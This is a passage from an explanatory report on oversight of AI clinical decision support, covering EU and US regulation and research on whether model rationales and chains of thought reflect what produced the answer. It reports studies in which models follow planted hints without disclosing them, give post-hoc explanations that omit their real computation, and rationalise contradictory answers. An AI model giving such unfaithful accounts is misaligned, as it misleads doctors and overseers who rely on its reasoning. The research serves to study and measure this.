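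The wait could be longer for some products. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Antibiotic software that is left unchanged could therefore stay exempt for years, though regular improvements might end the exemption fairly soon. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

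### Medical devices and bank models

The antibiotic software can't use the AI Act's exemption, because Article 6(3) doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk as products. The more important law for now is the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021. Its Rule 11 puts software in class IIa or higher if it provides information that people use for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The wrong antibiotic can kill a patient with pneumonia, so the software could easily fall into class IIb or III.

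For devices in class IIa or higher, the manufacturer needs clinical evidence that the device performs as intended and a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that EU countries designate to assess products. The manufacturer may be able to use published studies or data from an equivalent device instead of running a new trial, but it can't replace the clinical evidence with a clear rationale.

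Rule 11 has no counterpart to Criterion 4. It covers software that informs decisions made by someone else, so the doctor's role helps bring software under the rule, whereas it helps exclude software from the American device rules. In 2017, the Court of Justice ruled on a similar product under the EU's older device law, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France (C-329/16). The software compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering and warned of interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The Court held that this function was a medical device, although a doctor could look up almost any of those warnings in a reference book.

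This caution may leave European doctors with fewer tools or slower updates, for the reasons that defenders of the American exemption give. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules, including changes to Rule 11 that would put some software in lower classes. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act may also reduce duplication. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law and other product rules already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that those rules can replace some of the Act's duties. The accuracy requirement seems a plausible candidate for replacement, because device law already requires clinical evidence. Article 14 is a harder case, since the Medical Device Regulation addresses user errors in general but doesn't name automation bias.

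US bank supervisors also asked for validation in its own right. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on the models that banks use, for example to price loans or estimate losses. They expected people with some independence from a model's developers and users to validate it. Validators would examine whether the model's design and assumptions made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened.

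Examining a model's design is a form of inspecting reasons, but a specialist with time and access to the documentation examines the whole model, while a doctor on the ward reads one rationale between patients. The supervisors also expected banks to validate models they bought from vendors. If a vendor withheld details of how its model worked, the bank was expected to do more testing, which could include changing the inputs to see how the outputs moved and comparing the results with those of other models.

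### Reasons for the person affected

Other rules require organisations to explain a decision to the person it affects. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that person considers harmful. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. This right would not normally cover the antibiotic software, because it is high-risk as a medical device and is not listed in Annex III.

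Article 86 has applied since August 2026, as the amendment didn't postpone it. But the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so an organisation could argue before then that it has no high-risk system to explain.

An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, written before the Act's adoption, asked what the new right would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. The Court of Justice has since confirmed that it does, in a February 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data about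 her would have changed the result might be. If the agency wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

This standard is stricter than the FDA's recommendations on reviewing a basis, because the explanation has to describe what the system actually did. A persuasive account of why someone might be a poor credit risk would fail if it had nothing to do with her score.

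US lenders have a similar duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

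Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and gives "length of employment" as the reason. If she has been in her job for eleven years but her file says one, she can get the mistake corrected. Validation would probably have missed it, because a model can be accurate on average even when one applicant's file is wrong. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations should help people in this way, by letting them recognise a violation of their rights, and that organisations should therefore disclose the data they used and how it led to the outcome.

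But the reason can be accurate and the entry correct while the model is still poor at predicting who will repay, and the applicant can't discover that from her own refusal. Appeals also come mainly from people who know a decision went against them. Applicants whom the model wrongly approves are unlikely to complain, and a patient who recovers slowly on the wrong antibiotic may never learn there was a better one. So even a well-run appeals process gives a biased measure of how often a system is wrong.

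Under Regulation B, a lender that wants its scoring system to use an applicant's age must develop and validate the system with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. Giving applicants accurate reasons for a decision doesn't excuse the lender from this requirement.

### Disclosure to hospitals

The US Department of Health and Human Services has also tried requiring disclosure to the people who use decision support. The department certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals have financial reasons to buy certified products. From January 2025, a rule finalised in December 2023 required developers of certified products that supplied predictive decision support to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each tool. These included the tool's purpose, the uses to avoid, the data used to develop it, how the developer had checked it for fairness, and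 how well it performed.

The rule set no minimum level of performance. For some items, including validation on data from outside the developer's own sources, the developer could indicate that the information was not available. Even that answer would help a hospital choose between two products, since it would show that one had never been tested elsewhere. The rule could also apply to software that the FDA didn't regulate, including products exempt under Criterion 4.

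In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these requirements, which it called "model card" requirements, as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. The FDA only recommends that developers disclose validation results. Under the proposal, a hospital would therefore have to rely much more on its own bargaining power to learn how an exempt product performed, and a small rural hospital may have little bargaining power.

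### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by automation, much as the GDPR does. Others emphasised that officials must keep their discretion to depart from an algorithm, or required human involvement to be "meaningful".

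The research Green reviewed suggested that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect of them, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. By assuming that people can provide it, he argued, the policies give governments and the public a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. They also let the agency and the vendor shift responsibility for failures to the official who was supposed to catch them.

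He proposed moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirical evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the algorithm.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share much of Green's scepticism, but they distinguish nine roles that a person can play alongside an algorithm, and correcting errors is only one. Others include treating people with dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility for the result. Evidence that officials are bad at catching errors doesn't show that they fail in these other roles, but it counts heavily against a rule that waives testing because an official will catch the errors. *On the Quest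 for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* is more hopeful about the corrective role, but an agency would still need evidence that its own officials met the paper's conditions, which is close to what Green asked for.

An agency could fairly object that Green's process would be slow, and that nobody scrutinized its officials' decisions in the same way. If officials working alone make many mistakes, delaying a better system also harms people. That is a good reason to keep the process light for minor uses, but a weaker one for skipping the evidence, because the agency can't know the new system is better without comparing its errors with the officials' errors.

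## How displayed reasoning is made and whether it reflects what produced the answer

Whether the displayed reasons had anything to do with a recommendation depends partly on how the software makes the text.

### How software makes a rationale

The version of the antibiotic software that matches patients to a guideline displays a rule trace. The program checks the patient's record against conditions a programmer has written, such as "hospital stay in the past 90 days", notes each result and looks up the matching row. The screen shows those notes. The same steps produce both the list of drugs and the explanation for it. If the trace gives a hospital stay on 12 March as the reason, deleting that stay from the record would lead the program to a different row. A trace can be wrong if a programmer changes a rule and forgets to update the wording on the screen, but a tester can find this ordinary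 bug by comparing the rule with the wording.

Nobody writes such conditions for a language model, which produces text one word or part of a word at a time. To produce each one, its network processes all the text so far, including the patient's record and the model's own earlier sentences. If the model writes that a hospital stay raises the chance of resistant bacteria before it names a drug, the network uses that sentence as part of its input when it computes the drug's name. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the input also still includes the record, and the network may compute "levofloxacin" directly from the colleague's note, regardless of the sentences in between. Finding out how much the chain contributed requires an experiment.

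Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 217 based their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that it accurately describes the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

People who use leading AI products usually see only a summary of the raw chain, along with the reply that the model writes once the chain is finished. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why developers may withhold the raw text: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final output leaves out. These are good reasons, but summarizing adds another step at which the true cause of the answer can be lost. The raw chain might contain "the notes already suggest levofloxacin, so that is probably the plan", while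 a three-line summary mentions only the fever, the cough and the hospital stay.

A post-hoc explanation is one a model gives when asked why it gave an earlier answer. The answer is already part of the input, so the explanation can't have influenced it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used something like a memorised table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, along with other features that did addition. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it gave a plausible account that left out the table, saying it had added the digits and carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

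Software can find the sources it cites before or after it answers. Some products search a library of guidelines and add the passages they find to the model's input. Those passages may shape the answer, but the model can also answer from what it learned in training and cite a passage that made no difference. Other products answer first and then look for documents that support the answer. A doctor can open the cited guideline to check whether it supports levofloxacin. To find out whether the guideline led the software to recommend levofloxacin, a tester would have to replace the passage with one that recommends another drug and see whether the software's recommendation changes.

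### Four requirements for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues call the requirements described earlier causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Their example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm helps to tell them apart. The model's chain calculates the third side as 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

- A step lacks causal relevance if a researcher can replace it with its opposite and the model still answers 30.
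- The answer lacks causal dependence on the steps if the researcher plants the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" in the question and the model now answers 32. The planted line produced the answer, even though the chain still goes through Pythagoras.
- A chain that arrives at 32 without mentioning the planted line is incomplete.
- A chain that gives the third side as 16 and later adds 13 without comment is unsound, even if it ends with the correct answer of 30.

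An attentive reader can spot the unsound chain, because 16 and 13 don't match. The other faults may not show in the text, so researchers look for them by changing something and seeing how that affects the answer.

### Planting a hint

In one well-known test, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, with example questions in the prompt rearranged so that the correct option was always in the same position (*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2023). As Barez and colleagues recount, the models often picked that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The position never came up in the models' explanations, which gave detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

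Later researchers planted the answer itself. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version. The researchers choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and ask again. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Another model then judges whether each chain acknowledges the hint's influence, and the score is:

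acknowledgement rate = switches that the chain attributes to the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

To test the antibiotic software, someone could add "levofloxacin?" to the notes of a thousand patients for whom it had correctly chosen another drug. If it switched to levofloxacin for 300 of them and gave the note as a reason in 120 of those cases, the disclosure rate would be 40%. Open-ended questions make the test more reliable because a model choosing among only four options may pick the hinted one by chance.

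In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to two reasoning models, models trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. When the hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so a doctor can't assume that a long rationale discloses what influenced the answer.

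In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints from "unauthorized access" to an answer key, but only 53.9% of those giving a Stanford professor's opinion. The professor's opinion is the closest match to the colleague's "levofloxacin?" in the notes.

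These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young ran two classifiers over the same chains, and for the professor hints one gave 53.9% and the other 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, 59% in Chua and Evans's, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Cornish and Rogers gave the same model logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer who advertised a model as "75% faithful" would be reporting the result for one combination of model, hint and judge, and could have chosen that combination because it scored well.

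Young also compared the raw chains with the final replies, which are closer to what a doctor would see. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it found the hint in 93.0% of the chains and none of the replies. Keywords are a crude measure, since a chain can contain the word "professor" without giving the professor's opinion as a reason. But all 12 models showed the gap, and it exceeded 80 percentage points in five of them. On this evidence, the replies users see are a much worse guide to the hint's influence than the raw chains, which the developer holds back.

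### Altering the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the chain of thought. They cut it short and made the model answer from what remained, inserted mistakes, or reworded it. If the model gives the same answer after only the first sentence, the rest of the chain probably had little effect on the answer. If a planted mistake such as "the patient has never taken amoxicillin" changes the answer, the model was relying on that step. Rewording keeps the meaning, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact words carried information no reader could see.

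The answers depended on the chain of thought much more for some tasks than for others. Barez and colleagues also cite this work as evidence that chains become less faithful as models get larger, which is a reason to doubt that better models alone will solve the problem.

Tests that delete or edit a model's written reasoning can be misleading. A model asked for the square root of 144 may use the step "144 = 12 × 12" when it is there, yet still answer 12 after a researcher deletes it, because the model also remembers the fact. If a model does worse without its reasoning, it may have needed the extra computation rather than what the sentences said. Pfau and colleagues found that rows of meaningless dots, which gave the network more opportunity to compute, enabled some models to solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after suitable training. Edited reasoning may also be unlike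 anything the model would write, and the model may behave oddly for that reason alone.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting or editing anything, so their results can't be dismissed as a product of artificial hints. In one test, they asked a model in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes both times, with a tidy argument each time, can't have been led to both answers by the facts it cites. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that the rates of such rationalisation varied widely between commercial models.

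Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from a whole set of tests, because each test catches a different fault. Their audit, which runs to October 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not done so.

### Tests on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and gave them to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 92%, 86% and 89% correctly. Each gave up to five reasoning steps and, for every step, quoted the words in the question that supported it. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" in the question and asked again. They calculated three main measures:

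- Causal density is the average share of a model's steps whose removal changes its answer.
- The damage rate is the average share of removals that make the answer wrong, among questions the model first got right.
- The rescue rate is the average share of removals that make the answer right, among questions the model first got wrong.

Removing a reasoning step left the answer unchanged about nine times in ten for all three models (a causal density of about 0.10). The rescue rate exceeded the damage rate by 0.28 for ChatGPT, 0.16 for Gemini and 0.04 for Claude. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, and take this as a sign that the steps were often unfaithful.

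That conclusion doesn't follow from the rates, because they cover very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT got only eight questions wrong, so its rescue rate is based on those eight and its damage rate on the other 92. The published accuracies imply a damage rate of roughly 5% and a rescue rate of roughly a third, so the removals lost ChatGPT the equivalent of four or five correct answers and gained it fewer than three. Average accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The difference between the two rates was statistically distinguishable from zero only for ChatGPT.

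The researchers calculated causal density from all 100 questions, but it measures something narrower than its name suggests. They removed a fact from the question rather than a step from the reasoning chain, and the model then reasoned afresh about the altered question. The test can show whether the model needed that fact, but not whether the original sentence about it helped produce the original answer.

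Removing one fact at a time can also make a fact look irrelevant when it did influence the model, because other facts support the same answer. One of the questions describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in certain white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. If a researcher removes the silver hair, the other findings still point to that diagnosis, even though all of them may have influenced the model. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figure is a lower bound. A model that cites the silver hair is not necessarily inventing a reason, even if it would have given the same answer without it.

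The hint test is stronger evidence that displayed reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. The researchers searched for acknowledgements by keyword, so they may have missed a few subtle ones.

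The hint was practically an instruction, so the wrong answers arguably reveal little about the models' medical judgment. That doesn't explain the missing acknowledgements of the hint, though. The user still received medical arguments for an option that the model had chosen because the prompt named it. The researchers examined only the visible steps. The models' hidden reasoning may have mentioned the hint more often, as it did in Young's experiment, but a doctor wouldn't see that reasoning either.

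Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of the 2023 test by Turpin and colleagues, in which the correct answer to every worked example was option B. This pattern had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. A bias that misled older models may no longer matter, at least on questions like these, so a faithfulness result can go out of date when a developer changes the model.

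Bolla and colleagues used a similar deletion test on 150 MedQA questions and six models, two of them trained for medicine. They asked each model to list the key clinical concepts behind its answer, deleted mentions of one concept at a time from the question, and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score, the share of deletions that changed the answer, averaged 0.233. It was 0.212 when the model's answer was correct and 0.398 when it was wrong, a difference they call the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language.

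A simpler explanation is that a model almost evenly split between two options may switch whenever the question changes, and models are probably split this way more often when they are wrong. The researchers could have tested this by deleting irrelevant details for comparison, but the paper describes no such control. It does include a rough substitute, in which the researchers had a language model reword each question in three ways while keeping every clinical detail, and recorded how often the answer changed.

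| Model | Answer changed after rewording | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a concept the model had cited. Those three models' scores may reflect little more than unstable answers. Deletion had a clearer effect on DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, so some of the concepts they cited probably affected their answers. Instability could also explain why models that answered more consistently had lower scores. Bolla and colleagues interpret that correlation (−0.466) as a warning against trusting consistency.

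Their worked example adds to the doubt. GPT-4o-mini answers a question about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect and cites five concepts, three of which count as causal. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are the model's conclusions and not findings in the case as the paper presents it, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted. One of the rewordings also changed the model's answer.

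Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, found the opposite pattern. Two experts read more than 1,000 reasoning chains on logic, mathematics, biology and general facts, and labelled each as faithful or unfaithful. They labelled 77% of the chains with correct answers faithful (605 of 790), but only 48% of those with wrong answers (189 of 393). However, the experts looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations, so their labels partly reflect the quality of the argument. They would probably have labelled the levofloxacin rationale faithful, because nothing in it hints at the colleague's note. The two papers leave open whether correct answers come with more faithful reasons than wrong ones.

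### When the answer needs the written steps

A model can usually use a planted hint such as "the answer is B" without working anything out in writing, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain of thought. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore tried harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers gave models mathematics problems that were too difficult for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others had to be solved, such as an email in which the answer was described as four more than the solution to a brainteaser. The researchers also measured how well each model could work out the clue without writing out its reasoning.

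When the models couldn't use a clue without writing out steps, their chains almost always showed those steps. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also built an automated detector that received the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of the others. It did almost as well with clues that the models could use without writing out steps, so even an incomplete chain can contain enough for a careful reader to tell that something is wrong.

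This is good evidence that chains can carry real information, but it applies less well to the colleague's note. "Levofloxacin?" is about as easy as a clue can be, and the models often failed to mention easy clues. METR also counted a chain as faithful if it showed every major step, even if it misdescribed where the steps came from. In a made-up example from the researchers, a chain attributes the calculation to a dream and still passes. That standard may be enough for checking arithmetic, but a doctor deciding whether she has a second opinion needs to know the source.

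Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete chains as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out much of what happens in a large network. Many of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. When given more computation at the time of answering, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can influence the answer through the chain without being mentioned in it. For example, the colleague's note might lead the model to write more about resistant bacteria, and those sentences might then lead it to levofloxacin. The chain would have helped to produce the answer, as its defenders maintain, but the doctor still wouldn't know that her colleague's note had influenced it.

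Another approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model gives an answer and an explanation, and a second model predicts the first one's answers to altered versions of the question. The researchers compare these predictions with ones made without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

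In the antibiotic example, the predictor might have to guess what the software would recommend if the same patient had not been in hospital. The paper, which Davies and Bearman describe as covering 18 leading models, finds that explanations help the predictor. A doctor wants something similar from a rationale, because she could use it to judge when the software will go wrong. But the result depends on which details the researchers alter. If none of the altered cases removes the colleague's note, a rationale can score well while leaving out the note's influence.

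Developers may also be able to train models to disclose more. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a moral question that a model answers "yes" on its own and "no" when the user has expressed that opinion. Before training, the chain of thought doesn't mention the user. Afterwards, it gives the reasons for "yes", states that the model is deferring to the user, and ends with "no". The doctor would have learned what she needed to know about the levofloxacin from a sentence like that. Barez and colleagues report that earlier training methods had only partial success and that models often went back to plausible but unfaithful explanations on complex problems.

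Barez and colleagues argue that in critical fields, society checks what people say against other evidence, such as documents and licensing. They are replying to the objection that it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard than people, who also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions. Exams and supervised work, for example, validate a junior doctor before a hospital lets her prescribe, however well she explains herself.

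How much protection written steps offer on the ward depends on whether the model needs them to make medical recommendations, and many clinical tasks apparently don't require them. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks involving health records and other clinical text, with and without a request to reason step by step. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average scores of 82 models. The best models lost only a few points, and choosing a treatment might depend more on written steps than tasks such as extracting a diagnosis from a note. Still, if a model does as well without written steps, its answer probably doesn't depend on them. A rule that rewards visible reasoning could make some products slightly less accurate.

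Newer models may have less need to write out their reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without a chain of thought. They also report that in OpenAI's own tests, its chains of thought appeared less faithful in some scenarios than those of an earlier model. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning when it tests its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones.

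The developer of the antibiotic software could test whether the software needs the chain by running it on the same thousand patients with and without it. If the software chose equally well both times, it would not need the text the doctor reads. If it did much worse without the chain, the developer could then plant notes and alter steps to learn how much of what drives the recommendation is visible to the doctor.

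## What a reviewer can learn from reading a rationale

Even if a doctor knows that a model's rationale helped produce its recommendation, she may not be able to tell from the rationale whether the recommendation is right. Reading it helps her only if rationales tend to look worse to her when the answer is wrong. If the case for the wrong antibiotic usually looks as good as the case for the right one, she can read carefully and still approve the same share of wrong recommendations as of right ones.

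### Measuring what reading adds

Three shares describe how a reviewer and a system perform together:

- *e* is the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer accepts.
- *m* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts.

Out of all the recommendations, she accepts a share *em* that are wrong and a share (1 − *e*)*c* that are correct. So:

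error rate among accepted recommendations = *em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

Dividing the correct recommendations she accepts by the wrong ones gives the odds that an accepted recommendation is correct:

odds = (1 − *e*)/*e* × *c*/*m*

The term (1 − *e*)/*e* depends only on the software, and validation measures it. The likelihood ratio, *c*/*m*, is the rate at which the reviewer accepts correct recommendations divided by the rate at which she accepts wrong ones. If this ratio is 1, the error rate among the recommendations she accepts is *e*, however many she turns down. If it is below 1, she would do better to accept everything.

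Suppose the antibiotic software is wrong for 10% of patients, so the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. To halve the error rate among the recommendations she accepts, the doctor needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. To cut it to 1%, she needs a ratio of 11, which she could reach by accepting 88% of the correct recommendations and 8% of the wrong ones.

### An experiment with hard science problems

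In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured *c* and *m* for several kinds of rationale. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each judged whether eight answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1 were correct, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

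The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Along with the answer, the other groups each saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was right, or one with arguments for and against the answer. The last column below applies the formula to a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted (*c*) | Wrong answers accepted (*m*) | Likelihood ratio (*c*/*m*) | Error rate among accepted answers if *e* = 10% |
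|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 9.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 7.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 7.9% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 8.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 7.1% |

If these rates held for 1,000 antibiotic recommendations, 100 of them wrong, reviewers who saw only the answer would accept 54 wrong recommendations and 544 correct ones. Reviewers who saw the trace would also accept 54 wrong ones, but 675 correct ones. The error rate among accepted recommendations would fall only because reviewers accepted about 130 more correct ones. That is useful, but a rule based on independent review is supposed to stop errors, and the trace wouldn't stop any more of them. Reviewers who saw both sides would accept 47 wrong recommendations and reject about 290 correct ones.

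In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing a reasoning trace with the answer raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points compared with showing the answer alone, and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both, but more for correct answers. Palod and colleagues describe traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but the figures for traces don't support this.

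The paper also reports "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The researchers claim in the introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, but in their results it was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the trace. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure to the participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to conditions at random, so participants in the other groups presumably knew just as little.

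Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, offers another way to separate persuasion from information. It distinguishes a reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from her general readiness to accept, and measures the ability as:

*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*m*)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reviewer who can't tell correct answers from wrong ones scores 0, and one who accepts 69% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones scores about 1. The published rates give roughly 0.16 when reviewers saw only the answer, 0.57 when they saw the trace, and 0.54 when they saw arguments on both sides. So the trace seems to have given reviewers some information, but far too little to rely on.

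Even this small gain is uncertain. Each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% amounts to about seven judgments and could easily be chance. The participants were lay people, and experiments on clinicians are better evidence of what would happen on a hospital ward. The last column of the table also uses rates that the researchers measured when half the answers were wrong. A doctor whose software is right nine times in ten would probably become less wary and accept more answers, both right and wrong, which would move the likelihood ratio towards 1.

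### What readers found helpful

After judging each answer, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They called 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, even though DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations and a different model had answered the questions.

The published percentages imply that people who rated a trace helpful accepted 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones, while those who rated it unhelpful accepted 53% and 22%. Readers seem to have become usefully suspicious when a trace didn't satisfy them, but their satisfaction was almost no evidence that the answer was right. Participants rated the traces after judging the answers, though, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they already doubted the answer.

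This would make a rationale more useful to a doctor as a warning than as reassurance. A rule that waives other evidence because a rationale is clear and satisfying relies on the reassurance, which is less informative.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI was usually more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often, even an explanation that told them nothing, would have improved their results. The researchers therefore chose problems on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, and tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law-school admission test.

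On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. But explanations gave them no significant advantage over seeing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that such results occur because most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but give the person no quick way to check it. Their example of a useful explanation is a path drawn through a maze. Finding the way out may take a long time, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. Their example of a poor explanation comes from a program that wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights its opening praise, although the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted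 words may well have produced the answer, but they don't show whether it is right.

Fok and Weld compare 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judge that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, the pair did so only three times, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation. Fok and Weld already knew how the studies had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so the pattern supports a hypothesis but isn't a proper test of it.

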